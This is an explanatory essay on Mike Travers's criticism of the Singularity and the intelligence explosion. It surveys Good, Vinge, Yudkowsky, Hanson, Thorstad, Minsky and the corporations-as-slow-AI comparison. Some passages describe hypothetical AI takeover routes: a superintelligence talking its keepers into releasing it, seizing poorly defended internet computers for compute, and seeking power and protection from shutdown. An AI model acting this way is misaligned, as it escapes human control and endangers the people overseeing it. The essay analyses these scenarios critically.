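# Mike Travers's criticism of the Singularity and the intelligence explosion

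## Mike Travers and the argument he disputes

The technological Singularity is a predicted point at which machines surpass human intelligence and the future becomes unpredictable. In its most dramatic version, an AI system improves its own design, each improvement helps it make the next, and it soon surpasses humans and takes control of the world. Mike Travers, a programmer who studied under the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, criticizes this idea.

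Travers earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1986 and stayed for graduate work in media arts and sciences, the academic program of the MIT Media Lab. Minsky supervised both of his theses. His master's thesis, *Agar* (1989), describes an "animal construction kit", software that lets beginners build artificial animals from simple parts such as sensors and muscles and then watch how they behave. His doctoral thesis, *Programming with Agents* (1996), examines the metaphors that people use to think about programs. In the thesis, an agent is a small mechanism with a single simple goal, which a programmer understands by treating it as if it were alive and wanted something. Travers meant agents to make it easier for people to build worlds full of interacting objects, such as games and simulations of animal behavior.

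He later worked on software for biologists. The *Michael Travers* page on Neurotree, an online family tree of academics, lists him as a co-author of a 2005 paper on BioLingua, a programming environment that lets biologists write their own analyses. He goes by mtraven online, where he has kept a blog, Omniorthogonal, and later a set of notes at hyperphor.com. The six steps below come from the argument's proponents, not from his posts or signed comments. His theses and software papers don't show which of the steps he rejects.

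### The argument in six steps

A critic can accept the early steps of the argument and still reject the later ones, so it helps to keep them apart.

1. Machines reach human-level ability at designing AI systems.
2. They use that ability on their own design. This is recursive self-improvement.
3. Each gain speeds up the next, and the result is an intelligence explosion: very rapid growth that ends in a superintelligence, a mind far beyond the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking.
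4. One system pulls far ahead of all the others.
5. That system takes control of the world.
6. Its goals then decide what happens to humanity.

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, supplied the first three steps in a 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

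This reasoning works well for one round. A machine that is a better designer than the people who built it should be able to improve on their work, which is the machine itself. The second round is less certain. It depends on the returns to intelligence, meaning how much further improvement a given gain in intelligence makes possible, and Good offered little on that point beyond his confidence that the explosion would come. Later writers built models of growth to address this question. Good also assumed more than the first step in the list does. His machine already beats everyone at everything before the explosion begins, whereas a system merely as good as people at AI research, and mediocre at much else, would be enough to start the process.

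Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, did more than anyone to attach the word "Singularity" to this prospect. At a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, he predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended" (Vinge, 1993, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*). He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

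Vinge adopted Good's idea of a runaway process but was more pessimistic about the outcome. He wrote that the machine Good described would not remain a tool of humanity, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He also doubted that anyone could keep it confined. Even if it could communicate with its keepers only through a narrow channel, a mind that thought a million times faster than they did could spend what it experienced as years devising advice that seemed helpful but would also set it free. This is an early argument for the fifth step, that a superintelligence could take control even from people who were trying to prevent it.

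Vinge did not commit himself to the fourth step. A self-improving program was only one of his routes to the Singularity. Large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Several of these routes would spread the new intelligence across many people and machines. The important point for Vinge was that minds greater than ours would be making the decisions, and that we could not foresee what they would do, much as an animal cannot foresee what people will do.

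### From an explosion to a single ruler

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000, joined all six steps together. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) offered "a series of educated guesses" about life after Vinge's Singularity, for readers who already had a position on it. Yudkowsky defended the later steps most fully in 2008, in a long exchange with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. The collected version, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky and Hanson, 2013), has separate chapters on recursive self-improvement, the "hard takeoff" (an explosion too quick for people to react to) and rule by a single power.

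In *Reply to Two Visions Of Heritage*, a post from that exchange, Yudkowsky set out to list his positions without defending them. He puts the threshold for the explosion at or before the point where a system is slightly more than human and could write its own textbooks on AI theory. In his view, a system past that threshold can keep making strong improvements to itself, and these cascade until many of its abilities are near the limits of its existing hardware. He called this jump "FOOM".

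Yudkowsky measured the speed of FOOM in serial operations, the steps a processor carries out one after another. A two-gigahertz processor performs about 10<sup>15</sup> of them in a week and about 10<sup>19</sup> in a century. He considered that range narrow and thought any explosion would probably seem fast to people. But he did not insist on a week, and thought his argument would still hold if the explosion took two years, or about 10<sup>17</sup> serial operations. Showing that an overnight takeoff is absurd therefore does not refute his position.

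The arithmetic alone proves little, though. It converts calendar time into processor steps, but nobody knows how many steps improving a mind would take, or how much of the work would have to wait for experiments in the outside world. If it takes far more than 10<sup>19</sup> steps, the same calculation would suggest a slow process.

The fourth step requires a local explosion, which happens inside a single project while the rest of the world stays roughly where it was. Yudkowsky first argued that a well-designed mind should get more than a human does out of less data and less computation, so a small group of programmers acting as teachers, and later a large stock of electronic data, would be enough to raise it. The project would not need knowledge from the wider economy. Hanson replied that if an explosion took two years and became visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy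 the machine. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of".

The exchange shows how much the fourth step depends on the third. Rivals have no time to copy or stop the leader if the jump takes a week. Over two years, the leader also has to keep its secret, which depends more on spies, employees and governments than on the nature of intelligence. Yudkowsky (2013) later treated the issue separately in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He began from Good's paper and described the explosion as "cognitive reinvestment", in which the products of thinking go back into making better thinkers, and he devoted a section to whether such growth would be local or distributed. In a distributed explosion, many systems and firms improve together and trade what they learn, so the first three steps could all hold without leaving anyone in charge.

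The fifth step would produce what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a singleton. His 2006 paper "What is a Singleton?" defined this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and must have effective control over the major features of its domain. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a democratic or tyrannical world government. Bostrom thought that even a shared moral code might qualify if it came with an effective means of enforcement.

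A singleton could thus be good or bad, and it need not involve machines. Bostrom saw advantages in a singleton, such as an end to arms races, but also the danger that a bad one might last forever. The definition gives no reason to think that a self-improving machine would become a singleton. That claim depends on the size of the lead in the fourth step of the argument. Critics challenge this part of the argument when they compare a superintelligence to a corporation, which is powerful but has rivals and regulators.

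### Why the goals matter

If one system does end up in control, the outcome depends on its goals. Yudkowsky's early name for a superintelligence whose goals are good for humans was "Friendly AI", and *Reply to Two Visions Of Heritage* briefly explains why he expected the opposite by default. In his account, researchers with a shallow understanding of their own system build an AI that becomes able to improve itself haphazardly. The changes make it more capable, but some may also unintentionally shift its values. Eventually it becomes smart enough to guarantee that further changes leave its values alone, and they stay fixed from then on, whatever they happen to be.

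The good outcome requires a guarantee from the beginning. Yudkowsky wanted techniques strong enough to keep a system's values the same through a billion successive modifications. He wanted the guarantee to cover the system's internal criterion for choosing actions, not the consequences of those actions. He did not think testing could provide this guarantee, because a system might pass every test its builders thought of and still have the wrong values.

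He also did not want programmers to write in their own favorite ideals, whether libertarianism, socialism or making people happy. His proposal, which he called Coherent Extrapolated Volition, was for the AI to work out what people would want if they had thought their values through, and to act on whatever those wishes had in common. Yudkowsky imagined a good superintelligence setting up better rules for the world and then fading into the background, but he thought he had no right to program even that preference into it. In a comment under the post, Hanson objected that Yudkowsky would still be choosing what the AI would love, and that many people would see the attempt to build an AI to take over the world as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky replied that "love" was the wrong word. He wrote that wanting everyone's considered values carried out was his attempt to be fair, and compared it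 to sharing a pie when one could have seized all of it.

This part of the argument is why belief in the Singularity came with a program of action. Yudkowsky thought disaster was the default, a single misstep could be fatal, and the outcome would be permanent. If so, a small group that got the AI's goals right before anyone else succeeded would be doing the most important work there is. These premises have also led critics to call the belief religious.

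The people who took up this work called themselves Singularitarians, meaning that they expected the Singularity and thought people should work to bring it about safely. When futurists began using the word in the early 1990s, it meant only someone who believed in the idea. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 1999) gave it the more active sense. Yudkowsky asked readers to picture the last few years before the Singularity, with a personal AI on every computer and programmers openly discussing how to set it off. Everyone who took the Singularity seriously would then be trying to influence it, he wrote, and in that "madhouse" it would be hard to say who counted as a Singularitarian. He therefore proposed a list of principles that required activism as well as belief. The movement took the word "Singularity" from Vinge, but it is doubtful that he qualifies as a Singularitarian by this standard,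 because his own forecast worried him and he was unsure whether anyone could avoid or steer the event.

### Kurzweil's different forecast

Many readers know the Singularity from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, who makes a different argument based on a historical trend. He argues that each generation of technology provides better tools for making the next, so measures such as the amount of computation a dollar buys grow exponentially over many decades. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he extended the trend to predict machines with human-level intelligence by 2029 and a Singularity in 2045, with people merging with their machines along the way.

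The two arguments overlap, since Kurzweil also expects intelligent machines to improve their own designs. But in a 2007 essay, "Three Major Singularity Schools", Yudkowsky complained that people were mixing incompatible ideas. Kurzweil extends smooth curves past the arrival of machines smarter than humans and predicts what life will be like afterwards, which Vinge says nobody can do. If Good is right, the curves should bend sharply upward once machines are doing the research, so a trend that human researchers produced is a poor guide to what comes next.

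So an objection to one argument may not apply to the other. A blogger complained in *Schools of the Singularity* (2013) that Kurzweil was a computer specialist who knew nothing about neurobiology and imagined that neural networks were easy to build. Fair or not, the complaint is relevant to Kurzweil's dates, because he counts on engineers learning how the brain works and copying its methods. Good's argument requires only a machine that is good at designing machines, and that machine need not resemble a brain.

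The same goes for the familiar point that exponential trends in hardware eventually level off. That would seriously weaken Kurzweil's forecast, but Yudkowsky's explosion comes mostly from better software on hardware the system already has, so a halt in chip progress would limit how far the system could improve without ruling out a jump in intelligence. Conversely, evidence that a lone AI project gets less and less out of each round of work on itself would badly damage the case for an intelligence explosion. Kurzweil could largely accept that evidence, because his curves describe the combined effort of a whole civilization. His forecast doesn't depend on a singleton either, so it would still stand if someone proved that no single machine could take over the world.

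## Whether self-improvement leads to an explosion

The later steps of the argument depend heavily on the intelligence explosion. A system that could redesign itself would be much less alarming if its hundredth redesign took as long as its first and improved it less.

Travers has written about self-improvement in people. In *Morality for Exploded Minds*, the last of a series of guest posts for the blog Ribbonfarm, Travers (2013) attacks the idea that a person has a simple, unified core. In another post from the series, "The Government Within", he asks of productivity advice, "How can one will oneself to be more willful?" He says that more dedication to a goal is good only if the goal is right, and that the productivity experts ignore where goals come from and when to drop them. He doesn't discuss in these posts whether a machine's improvements to itself would speed up or slow down. Others,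 including Yudkowsky, Hanson, the computer scientist Nick Szabo and the philosopher David Thorstad, have argued that question in detail.

### A growth model

A simple equation shows what they disagree about. It is a standard illustration and does not come from Travers:

dI/dt = cI<sup>a</sup>

Here I is the system's intelligence, t is time in years, c sets the pace, and the exponent a describes the returns to intelligence. Doubling the system's intelligence makes it improve itself twice as fast if a is 1, four times as fast if a is 2, and about 1.4 times as fast if a is 0.5. The table starts with I = 1 and c = 0.1 a year.

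| a | I after 10 years | I after 100 years | Length of the first three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 36 | 8.3, 11.7 and 16.6 years |
| 1 | about 2.72 | about 22,000 | 6.9 years each |
| 2 | no finite value | no finite value | 5, 2.5 and 1.25 years |

With a = 2, intelligence reaches 10 after nine years and 100 about eleven months later, and it grows without bound as the tenth year ends. No real machine would become infinitely intelligent, so the equation would stop being accurate before then, but possibly only after a very large increase in intelligence.

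The dividing line is a = 1, and it is hard to tell from early data which side a system is on. After ten years, a = 0.9 gives 2.59 and a = 1.1 gives 2.87, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. After a hundred years, a = 0.9 gives 1,024, while a = 1.1 no longer gives a finite value.

The pace c matters as well as the exponent a. With a = 2 and c = 0.001, the explosion takes a thousand years to arrive. With a = 1 and c = 10, intelligence never explodes in the mathematical sense, but it doubles every 25 days, which would feel like an explosion to people living through it.

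### Yudkowsky's case for high returns

Yudkowsky used equations of this kind in *Hard Takeoff* (2008), a post from his debate with Hanson. He compared collecting the interest on a bond, which adds the same amount each year, with using the interest to buy more bonds, which produces exponential growth. He argued that the source of improvement had stayed roughly constant in the past, when natural selection improved brains and brains of roughly fixed quality improved technology. An AI that rewrote its own way of thinking would, in his view, also become better at making further improvements.

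He expected such a process either to peter out quickly or to go "FOOM". He thought smooth growth at a pace people could follow was unlikely, because it would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. A summary of his post from the previous day, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes the likelihood of anything resembling human-scale progress as "unbelievably low".

A commenter called Phil asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a six-month takeoff after saying that nobody could do the mathematics to predict a takeoff quantitatively. Yudkowsky replied with an analogy to the asteroid Apophis. Its exact path is hard to predict, but one can still estimate the size of the "keyhole" it has to pass through to hit Earth. He thought human timescales were a similarly small target, which an AI's takeoff would probably miss by being either faster or slower.

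Another comment supported Phil's side with what seems to me the better argument. People will do all the early work on the AI, perhaps for many years, and afterwards it will still rely on the human economy for parts, so its growth will start at a human pace. The keyhole comparison works only if the possible speeds vary widely and nothing keeps the process near its starting speed.

Other readers objected to the equations themselves. One pointed out that the growth rate in Yudkowsky's formula can take any value, so the formula doesn't separate fast growth from slow, and asked why he didn't estimate the rate. In a discussion of *Why AI may not foom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a commenter called this use of schematic differential equations "horrifically bad". The complaint also applies to the model above, which identifies the quantity that matters but provides no basis for choosing its value.

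Yudkowsky did offer some evidence for high returns. The human brain is about three times the size of a typical brain for a primate as large as us, and the prefrontal cortex is about six times the size. Evolution therefore did not need exponentially more brain for each step toward human intelligence. He admitted that the analogy was shaky, because human brains may differ from chimpanzee brains more in organization than in raw power.

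Yudkowsky also described how a slow process could suddenly become a fast one. In his example, an AI running on a thousand processors needs fifty years to carry out the improvements it already has in mind. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or legally rents many, and gets 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if that makes it only ten times faster at improving itself, the fifty years shrink to five. Each later improvement also runs on all the new hardware, so it achieves more. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile until the chain reaction sustains itself.

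Even with steep diminishing returns, where 10,000 times the input yields only ten times the speed, the example produces a dramatic result. But the supply of computers is limited, and a system can seize the internet only once, so whether growth continues depends on the returns to later improvements.

### Is there one quantity that grows?

The exponent also depends on how one measures intelligence. If a quantity grows exponentially, its logarithm rises in a straight line, so two people using different measures could disagree about whether the same machine was accelerating. Chess ratings show that returns depend on the method as well as the task. In the 2008 debate, Michael Vassar, a commenter, observed that people seem to gain chess rank in proportion to the time they study, whereas a search program usually needs exponentially more computing for the same gains. Yudkowsky found this natural.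 Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through possible moves, while Kasparov relied on regularities in the game.

Szabo, who designed a forerunner of Bitcoin, doubted that there was a general intelligence to measure. In a 2011 essay he argued that computers had taken over human abilities one at a time, including arithmetic, accounting and typesetting, each with its own period of rapid growth. He also argued that a general mind would lose to specialized software in the market, just as a person who makes everything at home loses to an economy with a division of labor. If he is right, the argument for an explosion fails at its first step, because nobody would have much use for a general machine.

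That forecast has held up poorly. General-purpose language models now write a large share of the code at the leading AI companies, whereas Szabo's reasoning implied that many narrow programs would do that work. He also wrote that text such as Wikipedia was nearly meaningless to a computer, but most of these models' knowledge comes from text.

Hanson made a related complaint in a 2011 post, "The Betterness Explosion". He argued that if "intelligence" means being better at mental tasks in general, then those who talk of an intelligence explosion are assuming that there is a general way of getting better at everything, which has yet to be found. People improve at thousands of particular things, mostly by separate means.

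The philosopher David Chalmers avoids much of this difficulty in a 2010 paper. According to *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, a summary of that paper, an explosion requires only some ability that helps a system build successors with more of the same ability, not a measurable "general intelligence". Skill at AI research is the obvious candidate. The rest of the argument then depends on other abilities, such as planning or persuasion, rising along with it, but a machine might become a superb AI researcher and remain mediocre at politics.

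### Reasons to expect diminishing returns

A commenter on *What I Think, If Not Why*, another of Yudkowsky's posts from the debate, noted that being able to improve oneself does not guarantee a cascade. Suppose a system's first redesign makes it 10% better, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. It can keep improving forever and never get more than about 21% better than it was at the start.

The discussion of *Why AI may not foom* points out that a program that is 25% efficient can double its efficiency only twice. Programmers usually get the largest gains from choosing the right algorithm, and later adjustments take more effort for less benefit. This is a valid objection to endless speed-ups of a fixed program, but it is weaker when applied to a system that learns to do new things, since nobody knows what 100% efficiency at thinking would be.

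Thorstad, who teaches at Vanderbilt University, has developed the case for diminishing returns most fully. His paper "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", which first appeared as a working paper in 2022, starts with the burden of proof. The hypothesis predicts that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude greater than that of people. Few things grow like that for long, so Thorstad asks for unusually strong evidence.

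He then argues that good ideas get harder to find. His main support comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Progress looked steady because the industry kept hiring. Yudkowsky had answered this kind of evidence in 2008. He said that those researchers all had ordinary human brains, and that the question is what happens when the researchers improve too. He also asked why the easy improvements should run out at or below the human level instead of far above it. This is a fair reply, but it leaves open whether better and more numerous AI researchers would outpace the rising difficulty of the work.

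Another of Thorstad's reasons is bottlenecks, since a process with many parts can go only as fast as its slowest parts allow. If AI did nine-tenths of a research project instantly and the remaining tenth took as long as before, the project would go only ten times faster. Thorstad adds physical constraints, such as the cost of chip factories, the energy computers use and the size of atoms, which limits how small transistors can get.

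His last argument is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Hardware improved exponentially for decades, but performance at tasks such as chess and weather forecasting improved at closer to a steady rate. Yudkowsky's point about Deep Blue applies here, since a better method can change the rate of return, but keeping returns high would take a continuing supply of better methods.

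Szabo argued from physics that growth that looks exponential eventually levels off into an S-curve. A computer can use only the particles it can reach, and even for a civilization spreading at the speed of light, the number within reach grows no faster than the cube of time. This is true but hardly matters here, because Yudkowsky had already accepted in 2008 that physical limits exist and argued that they don't affect his forecast if they are very high compared with a human brain.

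Szabo's argument about learning was stronger. He had worked with evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate designs and keep the best, and found that they do well only where a computer can simulate the problem accurately. They can design circuits because software can predict how a circuit will behave. But a program that tried to evolve better versions of itself couldn't tell how well a new version learned without running it. Every round of self-improvement would therefore include a slow, resource-intensive test, which is an objection to both the second and third steps.

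A commenter under *Hard Takeoff* reached a similar conclusion in 2008. He suggested that a working AI's code would probably be short and already well optimized, and that its "mind" would consist of a vast number of learned connections that the AI itself might not understand. Another reader answered that an AI need not improve itself, since building a better AI would achieve what matters. Both were right about a lot. Today's language models are networks of learned numbers, and engineers mostly improve them by training new ones. Each round takes computing power and time, so the idea of a program rewriting itself overnight fits these systems poorly.

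### Hanson's alternative

Hanson expected growth to speed up. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years or so in the industrial era. Another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to weeks or months. He disagreed that a few insights inside one AI project would cause the jump. Past growth came from many innovations across the economy, and he expected the next era to work the same way.

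This dispute came from a disagreement about what makes a mind capable. Hanson thought it was mostly knowledge gathered piece by piece, and he praised Cyc, a project that has been entering common-sense facts into a computer by hand since 1984. Yudkowsky thought the design of the mind mattered more. He wrote in *Hard Takeoff* that he would not fear Cyc on a computer the size of the Moon, "because there is no there there". Language models partly support both views. They depend on enormous amounts of human knowledge, as Hanson would expect, but they acquire it through a general learning method instead of having it entered by hand, which fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on design.

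Hanson also used Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, as a historical test case. In the 1960s, Engelbart planned to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and so on. The team produced remarkable work but did not take over the computer industry. Yudkowsky replied that the project was "insufficiently recursive" because the tools sped up a small part of the engineers' work and their brains stayed the same. He was making a bottleneck argument, much like Thorstad's, to explain why a loop with people in it shouldn't explode.

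Hanson's view is also somewhat less convincing now because he expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took up the case for gradual change in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds". He predicted that the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. Growth would be far faster than in the past, but people would see the change coming.

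### Evidence from 2026

AI companies now use AI in their own research, so a partial test of the intelligence explosion is becoming possible. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows AI tools closely, wrote that coding agents took off inside OpenAI in 2026, as they had almost everywhere else. This is evidence of adoption, but to demonstrate an explosion, OpenAI would also need to show that each generation of models arrives sooner, or improves more, because the previous generation helped build it.

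Heavy use of AI doesn't necessarily bring much faster progress. At a company where AI writes most of the code, people might still have to steer or contribute to 90% of the changes. If all changes used to take equal effort and the other 10% now take none, the work goes only about 11% faster. The gain could be larger, because AI would also help with the changes that people steer, but writing code is only one part of AI research.

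If the imagined company's progress stayed on its earlier trend, that would fit Thorstad's bottlenecks well, but it would also fit Yudkowsky's explanation of Engelbart, so it wouldn't refute Yudkowsky. It would count against a looser version of the argument, in which growth takes off as soon as machines do most of the programming. But a steady trend would be weak evidence about the exponent, since growth looks almost the same for years whether the exponent is just below or just above 1. Steady progress could even mean AI is helping a lot while the remaining problems get harder at about the same rate.

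Mingchen Zhuge of King Abdullah University of Science and Technology is the main contact for a workshop on recursive self-improvement at a leading machine-learning conference. He told the news site Foom that he saw the work as "at an early stage". The disagreement should become easier to test as a smaller share of the work needs people. If bottlenecks are the main obstacle, progress should speed up as companies remove them, but if good ideas are running out faster than AI can find them, progress could stay level even after people are no longer involved.

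## Whether one superintelligence would take control

Even after a very fast intelligence explosion, the leading system could take control of the world only if it acted as a single agent with stable goals and overpowered everyone else. Minsky's theory of the mind gives some reason to doubt that it would act as a single agent. Other critics accept that powerful, single-minded agents are dangerous but say that people have long lived with them in the form of corporations.

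### Minds made of parts

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky proposed that a mind consists of a great many small processes, which he called agents, each doing something too simple to need intelligence. He argued that intelligence comes from the way they work together. His main example is a child stacking blocks. An agent called Builder starts the tower, adds blocks and stops when the tower is high enough. To add a block, Builder switches on other agents that find a block, pick it up and put it in place, and these rely in turn on agents for seeing, grasping and moving. Builder and the agents that move the hand contain no instructions for each other's tasks.

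Agents also compete. The child has a Wrecker, which knocks towers down. Builder and Wrecker both belong to a larger group of agents for play, and play competes with eating and sleeping. Minsky suggested the principle of noncompromise, the principle that the longer the agents within a group stay in conflict, the weaker the group becomes against its rivals. If Builder and Wrecker deadlock, play weakens and the child wanders off to eat. What the child wants at any moment depends on which agents are dominant.

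In his Ribbonfarm posts, Travers similarly attacks the idea of a unified core, but he is writing about people. Applied to a superintelligence, Minsky's theory would cast doubt on Yudkowsky's prediction that a self-improving AI will eventually fix its values in place, because a mind of competing agents might have no single set of values to fix. The agents dominant at the time could try to make their own aims permanent, but the others might block them. As the AI gained new abilities, new agents would also join the contest and keep upsetting the balance.

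But under this theory, such a mind could still pursue a lasting goal. By Minsky's account people have minds of this kind, and some of them pursue one ambition for decades. He described how one part of a mind can exploit another to keep a plan going. When he was getting bored with a problem, he imagined that a competitor, "Professor Challenger", was about to solve it, and his anger kept him working. Builder, too, consists of many agents steadily pursuing one goal, at least until something stronger interrupts. Minsky also thought single-minded machines were possible. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook credits him with suggesting that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might take over all the Earth's resources to build computers for the job.

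A self-improving program might also rewrite itself to remove the parts that hinder it. People can't do this with, for example, their wish to sleep.

A mind made of competing agents might have good reason to make its preferences consistent, since inconsistent ones can lead it to pay for changes that leave it no better off. Suppose its agents form three equal groups that rank projects A, B and C differently. The first group's ranking is A > B > C, the second's is B > C > A, and the third's is C > A > B. If the majority decides, the mind prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with A, it will pay a small fee to switch to C, another to switch to B, and a third to return to A, so it ends up with the project it started with after paying three fees.

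The mind could avoid this loss without becoming unified. If every group had a veto, the mind would stay with A, because the first group would block any switch. In the 2019 essay "Why Subagents?", AI safety researcher John Wentworth described minds like this, which behave sensibly without a single ranking of everything.

Vetoes would not make such a mind safe. More computing power, more money and protection from being switched off would help every group pursue its goals, so no group would have a reason to object to them. The groups could therefore agree to take control of the world even if they never agreed on what to do with it. This makes Minsky's theory a better objection to the idea that a superintelligence would have one permanent goal than to the idea that it would seek power.

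### Corporations as "slow AIs"

A company is also a collection of parts that pursues a goal, and the comparison between companies and hostile AI became popular in December 2017. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, an essay for BuzzFeed, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the task of picking strawberries. It keeps redesigning itself to pick more, and eventually destroys civilization to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang found it odd that a machine clever enough to defeat humanity could not step back and ask whether its plan was a good idea, until he realized that corporations behave this way. He wrote that the people who run them are capable of such reflection, but capitalism doesn't reward them for it.

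Later that month, in his talk *Dude, you broke the Future!* at a hackers' conference in Leipzig, Charles Stross described corporations as very old and very slow AIs. He called Musk's car company, Tesla, a battery maximizer, by analogy with the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Cory Doctorow, another science fiction writer, summarized the talk on Boing Boing (2017) and wrote that he, Chiang and Stross shared the "slow AI" idea.

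Others had made the comparison before these three pieces. A few weeks before Chiang's essay, an article on ZNetwork, a left-wing site, argued that humanity already faced an existential threat from an artificial intelligence it had created hundreds of years ago, the corporation. *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, a 2013 post on Tim Maly's blog Quiet Babylon, had made the case in more detail. Benjamin Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, had made the comparison a year before Maly's post. Stross himself had written in a 2010 blog post, "Invaders from Mars", that corporations were hive organisms with goals unlike those of people. In 1950, the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that an organization that uses people as cogs is a machine, even if its parts are flesh and blood.

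These writers drew different conclusions. Kuipers thought the risk of a robot takeover was very small. He wanted people to work out what rights and duties corporations should have, since humans and corporations were two kinds of intelligent being already sharing the planet. Maly's Quiet Babylon post has the most careful parallel with the AI argument. It starts with an AI that people reward by pressing a button whenever it gives a right answer. The AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to kill everyone and have the button pressed much faster. Maly suggested that profit might have been like the button. For a long time, companies could best make money by inventing things and improving their customers' lives, so pursuing profit was close to pursuing human welfare. Once companies were powerful enough to reshape politics and the planet, the two goals diverged. He asked, "What if capitalism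 has gone feral", but added that he had put the idea together quickly and it needed about a million caveats.

Chiang mainly added a psychological explanation. He thought billionaires such as Musk and Bill Gates expected a superintelligence to "stop at nothing to achieve its goals" because they had run their own companies that way. He also found it ironic that technologists wanted to build "friendly" AI when society had never taught corporations any ethics. Among these writers, Stross and Doctorow emphasized slowness the most.

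### How far the likeness goes

The likeness is closest for goals. A company measures its success in money, which is an imperfect measure of what it does for people, so a factory can be profitable because it pollutes a river for free. But companies don't pursue profit as single-mindedly as the strawberry machine pursues strawberries. Managers award themselves high pay, founders have hobbies, and departments fight over budgets, much as Builder and Wrecker do. A commenter on *The UFAI among us*, a post on the forum LessWrong ("UFAI" stands for "unfriendly AI"), argued that Apple's goal is to make money for its shareholders, and that employees can influence its behavior only through the market, as customers do. But the shareholders are people who can vote for a different goal, whereas Yudkowsky's superintelligence would prevent anyone from changing its goals.

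Companies also make decisions slowly, through meetings, and large ones often take months. John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded Standard Oil in 1870, and the US government had four decades to respond before it broke the company up in 1911. Vinge's imagined mind, which runs a million times faster than a human one, would do about 19,000 years of human thinking in a week. Real systems may never come near that speed, but any large difference in speed would make it less reassuring that people have survived corporations so far.

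Software is also easier to copy than a company. A restaurant chain can use the same menu and handbook in every town, but it has to hire and train new cooks, and it can't copy its best manager. Software can be running in a thousand places within hours if there are enough computers. All the copies start with the same abilities and goals, so they may avoid some of the quarrels that slow down a company as it grows. The physicist Geoffrey West has found that profit per employee tends to shrink as companies get larger, because bureaucracy outweighs the savings from size.

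The most important difference is probably that corporations need people. A company whose directors decided to turn the Earth into strawberry fields would need its employees to carry out the plan, and they could refuse, strike or call the police. It would also lose its customers. In that sense, a corporation can't do what the AI in the button scenario does. An AI would also need people while they ran its power stations and made its chips, but it would need them less as machines took over the work. So would a company that replaced its staff with AI. It would still be a corporation, but a much faster one, with nobody inside able to refuse.

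Corporations are subject to the law because the state creates them. Courts can fine them, break them up or imprison their directors. Maly's answer was that corporations use money to influence the people who write the laws, and that neither the left nor the right in America seems able to stop them. That influence is a serious problem, but it falls far short of putting corporations beyond the law. A singleton, by Bostrom's definition, would have no authority above it.

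In *Dude you broke the future*, a discussion on the site MetaFilter, a reader made a related objection to Stross. The reader wrote that corporations exist among other corporations and within a society, and are capable of some introspection and adaptation, whereas a paperclip maximizer that had already overpowered everyone would not be corrected in these ways.

### Are corporations superintelligent?

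Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thought that Chiang's comparison proved nothing about AI. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), he imagined someone noticing how much a fusion power plant would resemble a star and concluding that stars are the real fusion power plants and that nobody will ever build one on Earth. The resemblance doesn't suggest that only one of the two can exist, and stars are, if anything, evidence that fusion works.

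Alexander also noticed that Chiang was accusing the billionaires of projection, or seeing their own traits in something else. Even if Chiang is right about Musk and Gates, projection doesn't explain why Good and Vinge worried about controlling such machines decades earlier. A belief can also be true even when people hold it for bad reasons.

A different reply is that corporations are not superintelligent in the relevant sense. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to found, argues that corporations far outperform individuals only on work that can be divided among many people. Boeing, for example, can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could. On other work, a corporation performs at about the level of a capable person. In 2010 a company the size of Microsoft could have hired a very strong player of the board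 game Go, but it probably could not have combined thousands of employees into a player who beat the world champion.

A real chess game supports this. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people who discussed each move online and voted on it, with advice from several strong young players. Kasparov won after 62 moves. He called the game exceptionally hard, so the crowd was clearly much better than its average member, but it was not better than the best individual. Two years earlier, a single computer, Deep Blue, had beaten him in a match.

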